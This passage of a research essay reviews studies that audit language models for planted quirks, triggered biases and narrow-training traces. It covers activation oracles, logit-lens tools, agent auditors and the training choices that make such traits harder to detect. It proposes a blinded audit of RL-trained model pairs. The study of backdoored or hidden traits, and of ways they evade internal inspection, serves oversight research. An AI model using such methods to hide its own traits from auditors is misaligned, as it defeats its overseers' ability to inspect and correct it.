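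The researchers then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5. With five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent correctly described the training in detail for 30% of the organisms, and the second for 1%.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the trained model's activations along δ with the original model's. All three models tested then predicted the training texts worse, but the Qwen and Llama models predicted ordinary web text better, as expected if the constant bias had been hurting them there. The Gemma result was unclear because replacing other directions disturbed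 that model about as much.

A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose training can shift an activation by b on every text, and by a further c only on texts about cakes. Cake texts need a total shift of 1 and all other texts need 0. If a share p of the training texts is about cakes, the average squared error is

p(1 − b − c)² + (1 − p)b²

When p = 1, only the sum b + c matters, as with the two pathways to refusal, so training may put much of the shift into b, which shows up on any text. If even a few of the texts are about something else, the best solution is b = 0 and c = 1, and the trace on unrelated text disappears.

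RL on a wide range of tasks is more like the second case. A constant bias towards one behaviour would lose reward on many prompts, and a pathway that triggers a web search only when a source line is present may not show up on text without one. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. The 91% therefore shows how well an agent can identify narrow training, and probably overstates how well it would identify a trait that arose in a normal RL run.

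### Which changes weaken the traces?

If the calculation is right, adding a little unrelated data should greatly reduce the traces. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts, and 4,000 extra texts reduced the traces considerably. With 40,000 extra texts, the agent's average grade no longer rose above the level for recognising the subject. Training on fewer documents also weakened the traces. But both changes can weaken the trait itself, so a trait may be harder to find simply because it is weaker. Mixing in web text did reduce belief in the false facts, particularly in the Llama model.

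Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this. They used seven training methods to build 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points of a reference model. They also compared models trained with and without an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as easy in four.

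The two studies disagree less than it seems. Szablewski and colleagues also used the logit lens, and where its results rose above the noise, mixing in unrelated data tended to weaken the signal. Activation oracles may detect signs of a quirk other than a constant shift. Mixing also made some quirks easier to find, which the calculation can't explain, so adding unrelated data is not a reliable way to make a test realistic.

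Two other changes worked more consistently. One mixed the quirk into the preference data of a model's original DPO stage instead of adding a separate stage at the end. The other trained a fresh model to imitate the answers of a model that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, 16.3% in the imitators, and 10.8% in the models with the quirk built into the DPO stage. The researchers did not test quirks from RLVR, which they say could leave quite different signs.

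Training examples without the trigger may also help. Wang, Bau and Wallace gave Llama-3.1-8B biases about patients by training it on 1,500 medical questions with the trigger and 500 without it, on which it had to give the original answer. The resulting models showed almost no readable trace on unrelated text, even without chat data mixed in. In terms of the calculation, the 500 questions distinguish a bias that always applies from one that applies only when the trigger is present, though other details of the training could also be responsible. Adding chat data only made the models' written reasoning less natural.

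### Planted correlates and a missing experiment

These medical models, whose decisions depend on a planted correlate, provide the closest thing to the test an auditor of RL would want. One group of models diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, another recommends more aggressive treatment for younger patients, and a third gives Asian patients lower doses. Paired questions that differ in the patient's description confirm these biases.

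An AI agent audited 163 of these models, starting from ten biased answers from each. Its success depended mostly on which bias the model had, with race the easiest to find and age the hardest. All three internal tools (honesty steering, SAEs and a relative of the logit lens) helped with race, but honesty steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Questioning alone worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). As in AuditBench, every model had something to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace also used SFT and DPO, so the models never had to discover the correlate by earning reward.

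Other studies use RL but don't include a blind audit. Yang and colleagues planted cues for tool use with GRPO and measured the effects only through behaviour. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) takes a similar approach to multiple-choice questions in which the correct option looks more authentic than the others. It trains two copies of Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and measures how much accuracy each loses when a wrong option looks authentic instead. Beigi and colleagues did examine the internals of models trained by RL, but they knew in advance what to look for. Højmark and colleagues validated the grader gap on models of known loyalty, but those models came from fine-tuning rather than RL. A brief search found no study that trains models by RL with a planted correlate, establishes which of them rely on it, and has blinded auditors examine their internals.

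Such a study would need pairs of models like the twins in the two-pathway example, which earn equal reward for different reasons. Researchers could start many RL runs from one checkpoint with different random seeds, on data where the cue and the intended reason nearly always coincide. Runs can diverge by chance, as Mishra and colleagues' did after corrective training. This would be cleaner than strengthening one pathway before RL begins, because fine-tuning for that purpose could leave traces of its own, which the auditor might detect instead of the effect of RL. The researchers would measure each model's cue effect with paired inputs, keep the results secret, and match models that earned the same reward but differ in how much they rely on the cue.

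The auditors would get both models in a pair, along with the starting checkpoint and the training prompts, and would have to say which model relies on the cue. One group could only question the models, while another with the same total budget could also use tools that examine the models' internals. In one round, both groups could write their own prompts. In another, they could use only prompts like those in training, on which the two models behave alike. This second round imitates the case where a model relies on a correlate that nobody has thought to test. Someone who sees only the answers in that round should do no better than guessing. Unless the models' written reasoning reveals the difference, any better result would have to come from examining the internals.

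With 20 pairs, an auditor who guessed would get 15 or more right only 2% of the time, while one who is right about 80% of pairs would do so about four times in five. Since Yang and colleagues planted their cues with very short GRPO runs, training enough models to find 20 pairs should be feasible. But this test can't show how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a harmless pair, because the auditor knows that exactly one model in each pair relies on the cue. To measure that, auditors would also have to judge single models without knowing how many rely on the intended reason.
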